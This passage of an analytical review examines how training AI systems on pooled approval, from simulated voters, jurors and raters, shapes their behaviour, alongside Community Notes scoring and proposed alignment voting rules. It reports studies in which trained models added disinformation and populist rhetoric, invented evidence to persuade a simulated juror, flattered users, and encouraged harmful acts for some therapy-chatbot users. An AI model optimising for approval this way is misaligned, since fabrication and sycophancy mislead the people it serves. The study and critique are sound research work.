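where P is the probability that the model gives to a piece of text. El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's own service, which rejected the election task as unsafe but accepted the other two.

### Results in the three tasks

GPT-4o checked the test messages for problems. It counted speeches as populist if they used charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". It counted any number or statistic missing from the source material as disinformation. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80. This definition includes true figures from other sources and excludes false claims that contain no numbers.

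The table shows how often each problem occurred, with the relative change in brackets. Win rates are against the same model before training.

| Task and measure | Qwen before | Qwen, votes only | Qwen, votes and comments | Llama before | Llama, votes only | Llama, votes and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elections: win rate | – | 52.4% | 53.0% | – | 54.2% | 54.9% |
| Elections: populism | 26.7% | 30.0% (+12%) | 29.9% (+12%) | 23.0% | 24.5% (+6%) | 25.0% (+8%) |
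| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% (+22%) | 7.2% (+27%) | 5.1% | 6.4% (+26%) | 6.4% (+26%) |
| Sales: win rate | – | 50.1% | 50.5% | – | 56.3% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.4% (+57%) | 1.3% (+40%) | 2.3% | 2.4% (+6%) | 2.6% (+14%) |
| Social media: win rate | – | 55.4% | 57.5% | – | 52.8% | 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% (+139%) | 4.8% (+189%) | 7.8% | 6.6% (−15%) | 5.5% (−29%) |
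| Social media: encouraging unsafe acts | 1.6% | 1.7% (+6%) | 1.9% (+16%) | 1.0% | 1.2% (+27%) | 1.4% (+40%) |

Some of the largest relative increases involve few messages. The 189% rise in disinformation, for example, was from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. A commenter on the Language Log post mocked the "spurious precision" of reporting it as 188.6%. The number of Qwen's sales pitches containing misrepresentation rose from about 9 to 15, while its sales barely changed.

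The paper's abstract also combines results from different models. It reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. The gain came from Llama trained on votes and comments, but both increases came from Qwen trained only on votes, which gained just 2.4 points. That Llama model produced 26% more disinformation and 8% more populist rhetoric.

The abstract pairs Llama's sales gain under one training method with its misrepresentation under the other. The social media figures all come from one version of Qwen and leave out Llama, whose disinformation fell. The abstract that El and Zou presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning repeats all these numbers.

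Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on 88 of 100 messages. They saw only about ten clean messages for each type of problem, too few to detect a false-alarm rate of a few percent. False alarms at that rate could account for many of the reported cases of disinformation and misrepresentation.

It is also debatable whether populism is a fault. El and Zou accept that it can express genuine public feeling, but argue that it oversimplifies issues, undermines trust in institutions and divides people. They did not compare speeches with the candidates' biographies when testing for populism, so a speech that faithfully repeated a candidate's own populist slogans would count too.

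The problems GPT-4o flagged can explain only part of the extra votes. After training on votes and comments, Llama's speeches were populist about 2 percentage points more often and contained unsupported numbers 1.3 points more often. Even if each extra case turned an even contest into a certain win, together they would add only about 1.6 points to the win rate. Most of the 4.9-point gain probably came from changes the researchers did not measure.

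### Which voters the speeches won

The trained models saw a candidate's biography but nothing about the audience, so they could not target individual voters. They might have learned to use language that nearly all the simulated voters liked slightly more, or language that most of them liked and the rest disliked.

Rejection fine-tuning, which trains on the majority's choice, favours large blocs more strongly than fitting a reward model to pooled comparisons does. A reward model's training data shows whether a speech won 11 votes or all 20, but rejection fine-tuning treats both results as the same win. If 12 of the 20 characters shared a taste and always voted by it, they alone would decide which speech the model learned from whenever that taste mattered.

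Majority voting also amplifies a slight preference that all voters share. If each of 20 voters independently has a 55% chance of preferring the more populist speech, that speech wins about 67% of contests, counting ties as half a win. Text feedback gives the model some information about minority views, but the model can learn to predict a complaint without learning to avoid causing it.

The voting setup also hid opposition to candidates, because both speeches in each training pair promoted the same candidate and nobody could abstain or vote for a rival. A left-wing character who disliked a conservative candidate still had to choose one of that candidate's two speeches, so harsher rhetoric could not drive the character's vote to a rival.

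El and Zou report only totals, which cannot show whether the model learned to favor the majority. A win rate of 53% would result if all 20 characters chose the trained model's speech 53% of the time, or if 14 chose it 60% of the time and the other six 37%.

### How a reanalysis could find a tilt

The first step would be to calculate the change in votes for each character separately. If each character judged a pair of speeches for all 1,024 test candidates, that character's share of votes for the trained model would have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, small enough to detect a 10-point shift. Because about one in 20 characters would fall outside that margin by chance, convincing evidence of a tilt would require several characters to move in each direction.

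To see how populism affected votes, the researchers could look at contests in which only one of the two speeches was populist. If some characters consistently chose that speech and others avoided it, the model's rising populism would be evidence that it was courting the first group. If nearly everyone chose it, the model would have learned to please the whole audience.

*VoteGEO-Bench* (2026) reports results this way for a different task, rewriting political web pages to make them more prominent in AI search answers. The researchers kept the original and rewritten pages the same, changed only the description of the person asking, and compared the gain from rewriting for each person with the gain when the prompt described nobody. One rewriting strategy raised prominence for all 15 kinds of people with both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Describing the user did not consistently raise or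 lower the gain. This suggests a broad effect in that task, though the study measured prominence in answers rather than votes.

A stronger test would vary the mix of voters used in training. Researchers could use the characters' votes to sort them into two blocs with different tastes, then train one copy of a model on 14 voters from the first bloc and six from the second, another on the reverse, and a third on equal numbers. Both blocs would judge every copy. If the two copies trained on unequal numbers each pleased their larger bloc and displeased the smaller one, bloc size would be the cause. If all three copies used similar rhetoric and pleased both blocs, the models would have learned something with general appeal.

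### Training with a different audience

El and Zou repeated their experiment with a second audience, described by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. They assigned these traits at random and did not give the voters political views. In the election task, disinformation did not rise on average with this audience, but it rose by 25% with the film characters. Populism rose by 19% with this audience and by 10% with the film characters.

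They suggest that populist language appeals to people of many backgrounds, while unsupported claims may appeal to people with particular worldviews, which a list of demographic traits leaves out. They did not test this by comparing the votes of different characters.

The difference in populism may come mostly from different starting points. Before any training, 23.0% of Llama's speeches were populist in the first experiment and 20.9% in the second, although the model and its instructions were the same. After training, the figures were 24.5% and 25.0% for the film characters and 23.9% and 24.4% for the demographic audience, so Llama ended up about equally populist with either audience. The rise in populism is the best-supported result in the election task because it occurred with both models, both training methods and both audiences.

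The disinformation results are slightly better evidence that the audience matters. In both experiments, about 5% of Llama's speeches contained disinformation before training. After training, the share rose to 6.4% with the film characters and stayed near 5% with the demographic audience, but that difference is only about 14 speeches in 1,024. In the social media task, 7.8% of Llama's posts contained disinformation before training in one experiment and 5.9% in the other, so the apparent fall to 5.5% could also be largely chance.

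Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found that the audience had a clearer effect. They trained models to act as a prosecutor in historical trials at the Old Bailey, a London court. The model had a fixed list of evidence and three turns to persuade a simulated juror, and its reward was higher the more it raised the juror's stated probability of conviction. That probability started at 50% in one version and 10% in the other.

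After 100 training steps, Qwen3-4B invented evidence in 73% of cases when trained against the neutral juror and in nearly all cases when trained against the sceptical one. With the sceptical juror, the average number of invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The sceptical juror started at 10%, which left more room for improvement and may have increased the incentive to invent evidence.

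The experiment used one juror at a time, so it did not involve groups with conflicting preferences. But if a majority depends on sceptical voters, a model might learn to fabricate more to win them over than it would to keep existing supporters. When Wei and colleagues penalized dishonest and coercive tactics, the models used them less than half as often, but were also much less persuasive than models trained without the penalty.

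In *LLM Economist* (2025), simulated voters have known differences in preferences. Each simulated year, language-model candidates publish tax plans and the voters elect one candidate by majority vote. One candidate's reasoning described a plan that served its own interests "while sounding fair to the median voter". Majorities sometimes exploited minorities, but some changes of leader improved overall welfare. The simulation tests whether language models reproduce familiar patterns from political economics. It does not train a speechwriting model on the votes, so it cannot show what such training would teach.

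### How well simulated voters represent real ones

DeepLearning.AI's *Training For Engagement Can Degrade Alignment* calls the use of a few simulated characters to represent large audiences "a significant limitation" of El and Zou's study. How differently the characters behave may matter more than their number, since one language model plays them all.

*TextBO* (2025) optimized advertisements for a simulated population and found a similar trend of improvement when the experiment was repeated without describing any individuals. The paper also cites evidence that personal details mainly add random variation to a language model's predictions. Twenty characters played by GPT-4o-mini could therefore have much the same taste. If so, a model trained on their votes would have learned what GPT-4o-mini likes, and there would be few distinct groups of voters to court.

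Simulated groups can also be too uniform. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026), GPT-4.1 predicted that every Black voter would support Kamala Harris, but 83% did. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared simulated people with survey respondents of the same sex, age group, education and region. Two simulated people from the same category chose the same pair of options 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people. In 110 comparisons where the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the simulation matched the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51.

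If the characters are too alike, a reanalysis could miss a tilt that would appear among real voters. If members of each group vote together too consistently, training on majority votes would exaggerate the largest group's power. If the simulation reverses differences between groups, the reanalysis could identify the wrong winners.

Simulating more readers may not make rankings more accurate. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites a study of headlines from the website Upworthy in which a panel of ten simulated readers ranked headlines less accurately than a single prompt describing a generic reader.

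To address doubts about simulation, El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on people in a later version of their paper. The 38 participants compared pitches that the model wrote for 49 products before and after training on votes and comments. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost the same as its 55.9% win rate in simulation. The result was statistically significant, but the calculation treated all 925 choices as independent even though each participant made about 24 of them.

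The human test supports the claim that training on simulated customers can make advertisements more appealing to real ones. It provides little evidence that people prefer deceptive advertisements, because only 2.6% of this model's pitches misrepresented a product. At that rate, about one of the 49 pitches would be misleading. El and Zou did not run a similar test with voters, who might know enough about a candidate to reject an invented claim.

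## Counting rules that require support from more than one group

If pooled approval leads AI systems to please their most influential raters, counting approval differently should change their behavior. The largest test is Community Notes on X, which shows a note widely only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Researchers have also proposed new rules for training chatbots, but have tested them only in small experiments.

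### How Community Notes scores a note

Volunteers write notes that add context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the formula that X uses to predict how rater u will rate note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how lenient the rater is. The numbers f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides. The term i_n is the approval that neither leniency nor a shared viewpoint explains. X shows the note to everyone if i_n is at least 0.40 and labels it unhelpful if i_n is −0.08 or lower. Notes in between need more ratings.

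The algorithm learns all these numbers from the ratings and is not given anyone's political views. It works much like the collaborative filtering in recommenders, which use the match between a person and an item to decide what to show, but Community Notes excludes that match from a note's score.

In this invented example, 70 raters have a viewpoint of +1 and 30 have a viewpoint of −1. All are equally lenient, and μ is 0.2.

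| Note | Helpful, larger group | Helpful, smaller group | Helpful overall | i_n | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 63 of 70 (90%) | 3 of 30 (10%) | 66% | 0.30 | No |
| Second | 42 of 70 (60%) | 21 of 30 (70%) | 63% | 0.45 | Yes |
| Third | 70 of 70 (100%) | 9 of 30 (30%) | 79% | 0.45 | Yes |

The first note has more support than the second but fails because nearly all of that support comes from one group. In this example, μ + i_n is the average of the two groups' approval rates, so both groups count equally and neither can raise a note's score just by adding raters.

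The third note passes even though most of the smaller group rejects it. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a stricter rule, max-min agreement, which ranks items by their lowest approval rate in any group. Under this rule, the second note (60%) would rank well ahead of the third (30%). MaxMin-RLHF applies a similar idea to chatbot training.

The two groups count equally only because they are equally far from zero. If the algorithm had placed the larger group at 0.6 and the smaller one at −1.4, the first note would have scored 0.46 and X would have shown it. The algorithm sets the zero point as it fits the ratings, so a large group could gain an advantage if the zero point ends up closer to it. A penalty on large values should limit this. The penalty is five times as heavy for i_n as for the viewpoint numbers, so the algorithm tends to attribute approval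 to a shared viewpoint.

X also measures viewpoints on only one scale, "to avoid overfitting", according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). That scale closely follows the left-right political divide. One scale may capture the main division among raters. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) fitted a model with 200 dimensions to 34.6 million ratings, and the similarity between pairs of raters still had two distinct peaks.

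But a single scale can miss other divisions. Suppose 70% of raters on both the left and the right drive and 30% take the bus. A note that every driver likes and every bus passenger dislikes would get 70% approval from both political sides and easily pass. The rule doesn't require anyone to define the groups in advance, but it protects a minority only if the minority's disagreement shows up on that scale.

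### Accuracy, coverage and delay

The system's designers accepted missing some good notes to avoid showing bad ones. *Birdwatch* (2022), which introduced the algorithm under the program's original name, explains that showing low-quality notes would put the community and its reputation at risk.

The notes that do appear seem to be accurate, at least about COVID-19 and vaccines. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a study of such notes that found 97% of them entirely accurate, and another study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes for X, but the studies they cite are by other researchers.

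Most notes are never shown. Miller and colleagues looked at human-written notes that had either received at least ten ratings or reached a verdict. Of these, 10.4% were rated helpful and 9.0% unhelpful, which left about 80% undecided. A note needs about ten ratings to be shown, and 54% of all undecided notes, including those outside this sample, had fewer. Notes therefore go unshown because too few people rate them as well as because raters disagree.

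The shortage also delays notes. The penalty on large values keeps a note's score near zero until it has enough ratings, so even a note that both sides like has to wait while the post spreads.

Requiring support from both groups also makes it easier for a small group to block a note. In the example, the second note would fail if four of its 21 supporters in the smaller group changed their ratings to "not helpful", whereas eight supporters in the larger group would have to do the same.

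Organized groups have tried to suppress Community Notes on X by rating them unhelpful. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note disputing a claim that an account called Shadow of Ezra made about Jacqueline Kennedy. X showed the note after about three hours. Shadow of Ezra then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later X stopped showing it. Researchers at Columbia's Tow Center found at least twenty similar appeals by this channel and another. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused the reversal, but *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that a minority of raters can suppress helpful notes.

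### AI writers competing for the same approval

In September 2025, X began letting AI systems propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones to show. This makes it possible to see what AI systems do when success depends on approval from people who usually disagree.

The most productive AI writer is X's own Community Writer. It uses two versions of the language model Grok, one of them trained on data about which notes people found helpful. Another model predicts whether raters will approve of a draft. After submitting a note, the system checks its ratings every minute, separating them into three groups by the raters' viewpoint. If the note seems likely to fail, the system deletes it, which can happen after as few as three ratings.

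In June 2026, the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that X showed, while using only 22% of the ratings. By September, AI writers had helped raise the number of helpful notes per day by 86%. But Miller and colleagues judged the notes by rater approval and did not check their accuracy or report separate approval rates for left-leaning and right-leaning raters.

An independent experiment in Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) did compare groups of raters. They ran their own AI writer for three months and used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts. They had not trained the writer on ratings, but had told it to look for sources from across the political spectrum.

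On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored AI notes 0.098 higher than human notes, left-leaning raters 0.095 higher, and right-leaning raters only 0.012 higher. Li and Bakker also fitted a curve to raters' positions on the viewpoint scale. On that curve, AI notes lose their advantage among raters beyond about 0.55 on the right and −1.0 on the left. The AI notes therefore had broad appeal, but raters furthest from the centre, especially on the right, may have preferred human notes.

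The AI notes also cited sources with better reputations for factual reporting (3.48 against 3.21 on a 0-to-5 scale). This suggests that quality improved as well as approval, though a note can cite a reputable source and still be wrong. Raters were more likely to call an AI note unnecessary, often because the AI had taken a joke or an opinion literally.

Despite these higher ratings, X showed only 13% of the AI notes, compared with 18% of the human ones. AI writers could respond only after enough users had flagged a post, so their notes usually arrived later and received fewer ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 against 0.18.

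A writer can also raise its success rate by choosing easier posts. The Community Writer predicts which posts are likely to receive a helpful note and ignores most of the others. This filter removed 83% of posts from the largest feed available to it. The feed included 73% of the posts that eventually received a helpful human note before filtering, and 56% afterwards.

Such a writer might learn to avoid posts on divisive subjects, where left and right are unlikely to agree. Miller and colleagues did not test this. Indicator reported in May 2026 that eight AI accounts were writing half of all Community Notes, and that their choice of topics and languages reflected how their operators had set them up.

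### The Habermas Machine

AI can also help a group find wording its members will accept. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes Supernotes, a system that uses the existing notes on a post to write new versions, then picks the one that a simulated jury of varied raters rates highest. In tests, contributors found these notes more helpful than the best human-written ones.

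The Habermas Machine, developed at Google DeepMind, uses a similar process for political discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) describe it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, and a language model drafts several statements the group might endorse. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule called the Schulze method combines these rankings. The members then criticize the winning draft, and the system uses their criticisms to write a new statement.

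In experiments with more than 5,000 people in the UK, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups were also less divided after the discussion. The researchers analysed the wording and found that successful statements included dissenting views while respecting the majority's position.

The voting rule alone would not guarantee the minority's influence. If one draft beats every other draft in a majority vote, the Schulze method always picks it. Three people in a group of five could get the statement they wanted, even if the other two hated it. The minority's influence probably came from the drafting, which drew on everyone's opinions and criticisms. The experiment is therefore better evidence for improving the options people vote on than for changing how their votes are counted. Taking part also required much more effort than clicking a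 thumbs-up button.

### How much benefit a vote can miss

Several proposals would change how developers use comparisons to train chatbots. One way to judge such methods is by their distortion, which measures how much benefit users lose because the developer sees only their choices and not how much they value each answer. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define it as

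average benefit from the best possible chatbot ÷ average benefit from the trained chatbot

in the worst case, over all possible populations of users. A distortion of 1 would mean that training always finds the best chatbot.

The earlier question of whether a college admissions chatbot should mention the Pell Grant shows how the loss arises. Suppose 19 of 100 students need the grant. They value an answer that mentions it at 1 and one that omits it at 0. The other 81 value the answer that omits it at 0.1 and the one that mentions it at 0. Each student chooses between the two answers according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with the difference in value multiplied by a sensitivity β of 5.

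The students who need the grant choose the answer that mentions it 99.3% of the time. The others care less and choose the answer without it only 62.2% of the time. Overall, the answer that mentions the grant gets 49.5% of the votes and loses. A chatbot that always gives the winning answer would provide an average benefit of 0.081, while one that always mentions the grant would provide 0.19, or 2.3 times as much.

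Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. They also prove that one method achieves this limit. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mix of answers that no other mix would beat, on average, in head-to-head votes.

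Standard RLHF has a weaker guarantee. When β is 5 and there is no limit on how far the chatbot can move from its starting model, RLHF's distortion is above 2.5 but at most about 6.4. With such a limit, distortion can grow exponentially as β increases. This happens when raters mostly compare answers that the chatbot rarely produces, so the reward model learns little about the choices that matter.

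The problem may be less serious in practice. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) describe a newer result by Oko and colleagues, in which RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to β if raters compare answers drawn from the starting model and the developer caps extreme reward scores.

Low distortion protects the average user, but not necessarily a minority. In the earlier high-street example, Nash learning would give everyone the answer about lost parking, which the drivers like most and the other 40 people rank last. Standard reward-model training would choose the compromise, even though its guarantee for average benefit is worse.

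### Answers in proportion to support

Another proposal is to give each group's favourite answer a share of the chatbot's responses. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, call this population-proportional alignment. They point out that Nash learning, like RLHF without a KL penalty, would give even a 51% majority its preferred answer every time. A tiny change in the vote could then reverse the chatbot's behaviour.

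Under their method, a group consists of everyone with the same favourite answer. The developer doesn't need to know who belongs to each group, because the comparisons limit how large each group can be. If an answer wins only 40% of the votes against some rival, at most 40% of people can rank it first. The method finds each answer's worst result against any rival and makes the chatbot's probability of giving that answer proportional to that result.

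In the high-street example, the worst result is 60% for the answer about parking, 40% each for the answer about customers on foot and the compromise, and zero for the evasive answer. These figures add up to 140%, so the chatbot would give the parking answer 43% of the time (60/140), the answer about customers on foot and the compromise 29% of the time each, and the evasive answer never. Nobody ranks the compromise first, but these results don't rule out that 40% of people do. With only two answers, the proportions would match the vote exactly.

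This method also limits what a group can gain by misreporting its preferences. A group that makes up a share w of the population can raise its favourite answer's probability to at most (w + 1)/2, which is 60% for a group of 20%. This limit is loose, but standard RLHF has none.

Kim and colleagues' method is more proportional than RLHF, but its recommendations have lower average approval. They tested it on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Its recommendations beat a randomly chosen film in 59.9% of comparisons, while RLHF's won 77.8%. To measure proportionality, the researchers divided each film's share of recommendations by the share of people who ranked it first, and took the lowest result, which was 0.49 for their method and zero for RLHF.

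Kim and colleagues found a smaller trade-off when they trained a language model to answer people who preferred different writing styles. The proportional model won 84.0% of comparisons with the original model and had a proportionality score of 0.50. A model trained with DPO won 84.8% and scored 0.38. GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the answers, so these figures are less certain. Kim and colleagues also include a setting that lets a developer move gradually from proportional answers toward the majority's choice.

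Proportional answers represent each group, but they do not always give its members the answer they prefer. The chatbot chooses at random, so a driver may get the answer that bus passengers prefer, and a passenger may get the one that drivers prefer. The method also treats harmful preferences the same as harmless ones. If 2% of a therapy chatbot's users wanted encouragement to drink and everyone else wanted caution, the chatbot would encourage drinking in 2% of its answers, including answers to people trying to stop.

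### Different answers for overlapping groups

Brodkey and colleagues avoid this randomness by letting a chatbot use what it knows about each person. Their method, groupwise learning from human feedback, starts with a list of groups that the developer chooses, and a person can belong to several. They aim to serve every group about as well as the best single mix of answers for that group would, given what can be learned from comparisons.

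The method keeps a mix of answers and a weight for each group. When a person arrives during training, it blends the mixes for all the groups that person belongs to. The person then compares two answers, and the method uses the result to update those groups' mixes and weights. The finished system averages the blends from every stage of training.

The researchers tested this on ratings from 3,369 people who tasted the same four coffees. They converted the ratings into one simulated comparison per person for training, and evaluated each method on the ratings of people left out of training. The six groups were everyone, people aged 45 or over, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents, and people who worked from home.

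For each group, the researchers divided the average rating from the best single mix of coffees by the average rating from the mix the method served. The table shows this ratio for the worst-served group and for everyone together, and a lower ratio is better.

| Method | Worst-served group | Everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Groupwise learning | 1.08 | 0.992 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.005 |
| Groupwise method with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.012 |

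Under Nash learning, the worst-served group would have got 28% more benefit from its own best mix. Groupwise learning reduced this gap to 8%. It also slightly raised the average benefit across everyone, because people with different tastes could get different coffees.

Choosing among the coffees with equal probability scored 1.12 for the worst-served group. Pooled training therefore improved the average but did worse than no training for some groups. When the researchers let Nash learning move further from equal probabilities, the overall result improved, but results worsened for women, people aged 45 or over and people with little expertise. These findings, based on real people's ratings, show a clear tilt toward the majority.

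The experiment probably overstates how common such a tilt is. The researchers had already explored the data, and they chose three of the groups for having preferences opposed to those of the whole sample. A second experiment gave a similar result, 1.07 against 1.36, but it used a language model's ratings of six answers to "Why is the sky blue?"

The developer also has to choose the groups, and the method gives older women, for example, no separate guarantee unless they are listed as a group. Good results for people who belong to two groups can also hide poor results for those who belong to only one. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally large sets of people. One group contains the first two sets, and another contains the last two. If the system serves only the middle set well, each group gets half of the possible benefit, but the population gets only a third. Adding a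 group that contains everyone provides a separate guarantee for the whole population.

Adding more groups requires little extra data, but small groups require much more. For a group that makes up 1% of users, the dataset must be about 100 times as large to give the same precision as for the whole population. The system also needs a record of which groups each user belongs to, both during training and afterwards, so it may have to collect or infer personal details.

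### When serving each group becomes targeting

The table applies the training rules to the high-street example to show how much they differ. It assumes that nothing keeps the chatbot near its starting model, and that groupwise learning has data on who drives.

| Training rule | What the chatbot answers | Users who get their first choice | Users who get their first or second choice |
|---|---|---|---|
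| Standard reward model | The compromise, to everyone | 0% | 100% |
| Nash learning | Lost parking, to everyone | 60% | 60% |
| Population-proportional | A random choice of three answers | 37% | 66% |
| Groupwise learning | Lost parking to drivers, customers on foot to others | 100% | 100% |

Groupwise learning gets the most approval because each group receives the answers it prefers. This is harmless in the coffee example, but in the high street example only the compromise includes both effects on the shops.

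The same rule could cause more serious harm in a therapy chatbot. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, notes showed which users rewarded harmful encouragement. If a developer listed those users as a group, groupwise learning would treat harmful encouragement as the best answer for them. It would remove the majority's advantage but still produce the targeting that the chatbot learned from pooled ratings.

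A developer could reduce this risk by using groups only for matters of taste, such as tone or level of detail, and by leaving out traits such as dependence on the chatbot. But people who share one trait often share others, so even a group defined by writing style could contain many vulnerable users. Community Notes avoids the problem by showing everyone the same note, so a writer cannot win over one side with a claim that the other side never sees.

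## What evaluation by subgroup reveals

A developer can protect smaller groups of raters more easily if it knows how their judgements differ from everyone else's. Three studies have looked for such differences by ranking finished chatbots separately for people of different ages, ethnic groups, political views or languages. The rankings differ, but some published figures make the disagreement look larger than it is, and none of the studies tests whether training caused the differences.

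### Rankings by age, politics and ethnicity

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes a leaderboard called HUMAINE. All three authors work for Prolific, which supplies paid research participants and would benefit if AI developers decided they needed more representative samples.

The researchers recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain to compare 28 chatbots, two at a time and without knowing their names. Each participant chose a topic and sent at least three messages, which went to both chatbots. The participant then picked a winner or declared a tie, both overall and on four qualities, including trust and communication style. The researchers recruited from 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or politics within each country, and one person could belong to several.

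Arena's formula leaves out the rater, but HUMAINE's includes some of the rater's characteristics:

P(A wins) = exp(η)/Z, P(tie) = ν/Z, P(B wins) = exp(−η)/Z

Here ν sets how common ties are, and Z is whatever makes the three probabilities sum to one. A's advantage for a particular rater is

η = θ_A − θ_B + (u_A − u_B)/√3

where θ is a chatbot's general appeal and u adds up its adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. Suppose ν is 0.22 and A's general appeal is 0.05 higher than B's. With no adjustments, A wins 47% of comparisons and loses 43%. If the adjustments for older raters favour B by 0.26, A wins only 41% of comparisons with them and loses 50%.

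The overall ranking weights these adjustments by each group's share of the census population. A group therefore can't gain influence by supplying more ratings, although larger groups still count for more.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. But rankings within groups differed from the overall ranking by an average of 2.8 places for age groups, 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34, ahead of Gemini, and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the United States and tenth in Britain.

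A shift of a few places can reflect a very small difference in approval. In a ranking of 52 chatbots that Moondra and colleagues calculated from Arena votes, only 13 points separate third place from eighth. The third-placed chatbot would win fewer than 52% of its comparisons with the eighth.

Chance probably also explains some of the shifts. Each HUMAINE group made between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, or roughly 130 to 190 per chatbot, so a chatbot's win rate within one group has a margin of error of 7 to 9 percentage points. Petrova and colleagues' model reduces this uncertainty by using data from everyone. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole result, because the age groups were about as large as the others but moved the rankings about twice as far.

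Participants chose their own topics, so younger and older people may have preferred different chatbots because they asked about different things, not because of age itself. Petrova and colleagues also did not compare age with gender, education or income.

Prolific's *Writing* page summarizes later work on more than 100,000 comparisons, which found that demographics explain about 1% of how people judge. This finding is more credible because it weakens the case for buying demographically balanced samples, which Prolific sells. The same summary reports that raters reward substance over flattery by 2.5 to 1, but that pooled ratings still teach chatbots to be sycophantic. If so, the risk that chatbots flatter every user may be bigger than the risk that they favor one demographic group.

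### Arena votes by language

Moondra and colleagues studied 89,193 Arena votes with a winner and 19,375 ties. The votes covered 52 chatbots and prompts in 116 languages. The researchers had no voter identities, so they grouped voters by the language of the prompt.

They call a vote cancelled if someone else made the opposite choice between the same two chatbots. They put the share of cancelled votes at nearly two-thirds in their abstract but at 72.28% in the body, which is closer to three-quarters. Neither figure shows that groups disagree. If 64 of 100 voters prefer one chatbot, the other 36 votes cancel 36 of those, so 72% of the votes cancel. The same split would occur if all 100 people had identical tastes and found the choice fairly close.

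The abstract also describes the top 50 chatbots as statistically indistinguishable, because none would win more than 53% of comparisons with another. That figure comes from a 50-point gap on Arena's website, not from the votes in the study. A chatbot with a 50-point lead would win 57% of the time under the usual rule, in which 400 points means odds of ten to one. In the study's ranking, 268 points separate first place from fiftieth, so the first chatbot would beat the fiftieth 82% of the time under the usual rule, or 66% under the conversion in the paper's appendix.

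The evidence that rankings differ by language is stronger, though it has problems too. When the researchers fitted a separate ranking for each language, the gaps between chatbots' scores grew and each ranking predicted votes in its language much better. Grok 4, which came third overall, came last for the language family that includes Arabic, Hausa and Somali.

Small samples can produce the same pattern. Moondra and colleagues included groups with as few as 50 votes, or about two votes per chatbot, and tested each ranking on the same votes they had used to fit it. For Italian creative writing, they mention four chatbots that the method ranked together even though voters had compared them only within two separate pairs. Randomly chosen groups of votes produced smaller gaps than language groups did, which is evidence against small samples as the explanation if the random groups were equally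 small.

Chatbots also perform better in some languages than in others. Arabic speakers may rank a chatbot low because it writes poor Arabic, even if they like the same kinds of answers as English speakers. A low rank in one language therefore does not by itself show that its speakers prefer different answers.

A result from Moondra and colleagues counts against a tilt toward the largest languages. For each language with at least 100 votes, they checked how often the overall ranking gave the actual winner at least a 55% chance. If the ranking mainly reflected the largest groups, it should have done better for languages with more votes, but they found almost no relationship between the number of votes and how well the ranking did.

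They also report that five rankings together can explain more than 96% of votes, compared with 21% for the overall ranking. But a vote counts as explained if any one of the five assigns a high enough probability to the actual winner. Two rankings in opposite orders could explain every vote if the gaps between scores were large enough. The 96% figure is therefore weak evidence that voters fall into five groups with different tastes.

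In *Who Defines "Best"?*, Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026) divided the same collection of votes by topic. They found that about 30% of the prompts concerned programming or AI, and that chatbots' ranks changed from topic to topic. More than 1,000 prompts contained only a greeting such as "hi there". Voters picked a winner for 79% of these prompts, compared with 72.5% across all prompts.

Jung and colleagues suggest that these choices were arbitrary and add noise to the ranking. But a greeting leaves little to judge except style, so the votes could also show which tone people like. If the same chatbots consistently won, arbitrary choices could not explain it.

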